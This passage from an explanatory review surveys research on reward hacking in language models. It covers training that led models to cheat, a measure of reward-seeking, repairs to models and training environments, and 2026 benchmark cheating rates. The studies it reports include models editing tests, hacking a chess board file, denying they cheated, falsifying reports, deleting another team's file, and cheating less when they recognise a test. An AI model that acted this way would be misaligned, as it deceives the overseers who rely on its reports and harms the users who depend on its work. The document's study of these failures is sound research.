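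The researchers also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several public Claude models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that training on the 80 environments caused the change. It doesn't show how much cheating in training is needed to cause it, since all 80 environments were flawed. The model may also behave differently on real systems than in a simulation. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the sole cause of its models' misbehaviour.

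Cheating can also spread from minor to serious cases. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The model's cheating rate then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating required significant harm. The model learned to cheat from examples instead of rewards, so the result doesn't show how cheating starts.

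Not every model learns to cheat so readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one coding problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily, and nobody seems to know why.

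### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

The CoastRunners boat exploited its reward without any notion of what a reward was, but a language model can reason about how someone will grade its work. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model works out what would earn a high reward and does it. This may lead it to behave well, for example by leaving the tests alone because it expects a grader to catch any tampering. Such a model can pass tests of its behaviour but may act differently when it doesn't expect to be graded.

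To measure this tendency, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They wrote fictional papers, news articles and textbooks, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while the model's developers prefer ordinary loops. The other version swaps the two preferences. The measure is

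grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 50 points, so the model follows the grader rather than its developers. A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap. One that favoured comprehensions regardless of either would have a gap of zero, because it would use them equally often in both copies.

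Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. In documents where two other authorities conflicted, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

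The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then could finish the job only by using it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same whether its documents had taught it that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing at any cost, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on which it had learned.

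The researchers checked the measure on models whose leanings they knew. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, but the unmodified model already had a gap of 33. A positive gap therefore doesn't show that a model was trained to cheat, and the measure is probably more useful for comparing versions of one model than for judging a model alone.

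*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and found no such effect. This was a course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in many ways, so the null result doesn't refute the original one. But the finding about o3 comes from a single training run and may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

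Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A rough calculation shows why this might happen. If a million training episodes are divided evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets at most 100,000 episodes of practice. With a thousand environments, it gets at most 1,000. A strategy of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all million episodes either way, so adding environments reduces practice of the narrow tricks but not of this strategy. But solving each task as intended is also a general strategy, and the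 calculation gives no reason to expect training to favour one over the other.

The CoinRun agents stopped running past the coin once some training levels had it in a different place, because the reward on those levels favoured getting the coin. With a language model, doing the task and pleasing the grader differ only in episodes where the grader is wrong, and there the reward favours pleasing the grader. Adding more of these episodes would make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that the tendency may be hard to train away because punishing misbehaviour may only change what the model believes the grader rewards.

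### Repairs by safety training and by new instructions

After the model in the November 2025 study had learned to cheat, Anthropic's researchers gave it safety training, using human preferences and ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well on tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks, where it worked with files and tools. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have concluded that the repair had worked. Safety training on a wider range of situations helped.

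This repeats the pattern from the walking robot, where a repair made with one set of failures could leave others untouched. It may be more dangerous here because conversations are easiest to test, but agents with access to real systems can do more harm.

The researchers also changed the instructions the model received during training. When the instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Strict instructions not to cheat made the model more likely to sabotage and lie, as The Decoder reports.

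This is probably because the instructions change what the model learns from a rewarded trick. A model that is allowed to use the trick is still following instructions, but if the trick is forbidden, each reward for it also trains the model to disobey. A ban is therefore safe only if the environment doesn't reward breaking it. Allowing the trick doesn't stop the model from cheating, so a developer who wants working code still has to repair the reward.

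### Repairing the training environments

Anthropic reported that in February 2026 it noticed Claude Mythos Preview had begun to leave notes to "the reviewer" in its code during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The team discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before these habits appeared, and changed the training environments to keep the model from learning them again.

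Unlike most of the repairs described so far, going back to an earlier version needs no examples of correct behaviour and cannot disturb skills that version already had. But somebody has to notice the fault early, when only a few days of progress will be lost.

By spring, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated each one only after someone had fixed it. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

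Anthropic believes this work is a major reason its released models behave better than the one it trained on the 80 flawed environments. That is plausible, but the released models differ from that model in other ways. In September 2026, Anthropic added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

### Repairing an agent with its own failures

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, repair the model instead of its environments. Their method, FATE, works on whole runs, because an agent can end with a harmless message after it has already leaked a password. It goes like this:

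1. Run the agent and collect the runs that a checking program marks as unsafe or unhelpful.
2. Show the same model the task, its failed run and the checker's verdict, and ask it for several corrected runs.
3. Where the task allows it, reset the environment and carry out each corrected run to see whether it works.
4. Discard any that refuse a legitimate request, leave the task undone or break the rules for using tools.
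5. Of the rest, keep those that no other candidate beats, and train the model on a selection of them.
6. Train further by reinforcement learning on new attempts at the same repairs, then start again with the updated model.

In step 5, one candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Suppose repair A scores 1.0 for security and 0.6 for usefulness, B scores 0.8 and 0.9, and C scores 0.7 and 0.6. A beats C, so the program drops C. The program keeps A and B because neither beats the other. A reward for safety alone would favour A, or a refusal to do anything.

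The researchers repaired five open models with two rounds of this process and tested them on held-out tasks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The success rate of these attacks fell from 70–81%, depending on the model, to 47–54% after the repair. The models also completed more of their legitimate tasks under attack. In AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, compliance fell from 63–72% to 13–17%.

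The paper presents a 33.5% cut in successful attacks as a gain over strong rival methods. That figure matches the drop in one model's attack success rate after repair (from 0.812 to 0.540), so the advantage over rivals is presumably smaller. The held-out tasks also came from the same two benchmarks. About half of the existing attacks still worked after the repair, and an attacker who studied the repaired model might do better, as the Go adversaries did.

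### What counts as cheating

All the rates so far depend on a test oracle that can tell cheating from honest work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three such oracles on programming tasks where an agent could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. One ran tests hidden from the agent, another used a language model to judge the run, and the third checked whether the test files had changed. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

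Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Cases are hard when the rules are unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model plays one game of chess. The instructions said that the test would measure "your ability" to beat the best chess algorithms and that only a win would score. Astra had access to a chess engine, and nothing forbade its use. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

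Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five.

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the definition had no effect, the probability that the five games in which the model didn't use an engine would be exactly the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130. But five games are too few to measure reliably how well the new wording works. A model that used the engine in 45% of games would still have a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five.

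Hoang also tried 41 versions three times each in search of a shorter wording, then ran the best five in ten new games each. With three of the five, including a file that read only "Own reasoning", the model never used the engine. It used the engine in one game when "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability" in the instructions, and in three games when ability was defined as "your own knowledge".

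Hoang concludes that the original test can't show that Astra knowingly broke a rule, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that Astra misunderstood either. A model that knew what the tester wanted, and used the engine because nothing forbade it, would also stop once the instructions ruled it out. Astra didn't mention the engine, which fits this explanation slightly better, though a short final report might omit it for innocent reasons. A tester could learn more by asking Astra, in a separate conversation, whether using an engine would be fair in such a test.

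The distinction may matter less to a user than to a tester. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long points out that Hoang could try many phrasings and see which worked, while a user has to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant. Clearer wording can also fail. In an earlier test included in MIRI's report, a model cheated in 80% of runs under the original instructions and in 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

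*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the environment, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. Rewriting the board is not playing chess, even if using an engine might count as playing with a tool.

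Sometimes the test itself needs repair. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) listed eight flaws that recur in benchmarks for AI agents, and built a program that uses coding agents to look for these flaws before people rely on the scores.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models, on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was still using.

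| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%. With only 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so a score of 4.1% could mean occasional cheating in many scenarios or near-certain cheating in one.

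These figures don't show that the better models would cheat as rarely on unfamiliar kinds of task. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't have trained on those exact items, but they may have trained on similar traps. We also can't tell from an average over one set of scenarios how often the models would cheat in others.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that how two models compare can change a great deal from one benchmark to another. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's tests, but on a different benchmark, still in development, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. Nearly all of Fable's cheating on that benchmark came from two environments. The runs marked as cheating looked at first like mistakes by the grader, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but the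 numbers in those descriptions differed slightly from those in the code.

In one of the environments where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can sometimes recognise a test without being told, its cheating rates in tests will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

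peralice also gave Fable a programming task from an outside benchmark that had known flaws, and raised the target score so that honest work would not easily reach it. Fable cheated, in part by doing an unusual amount of its work outside the section of the program that the benchmark measured. This was a few days' work and only one outside task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.
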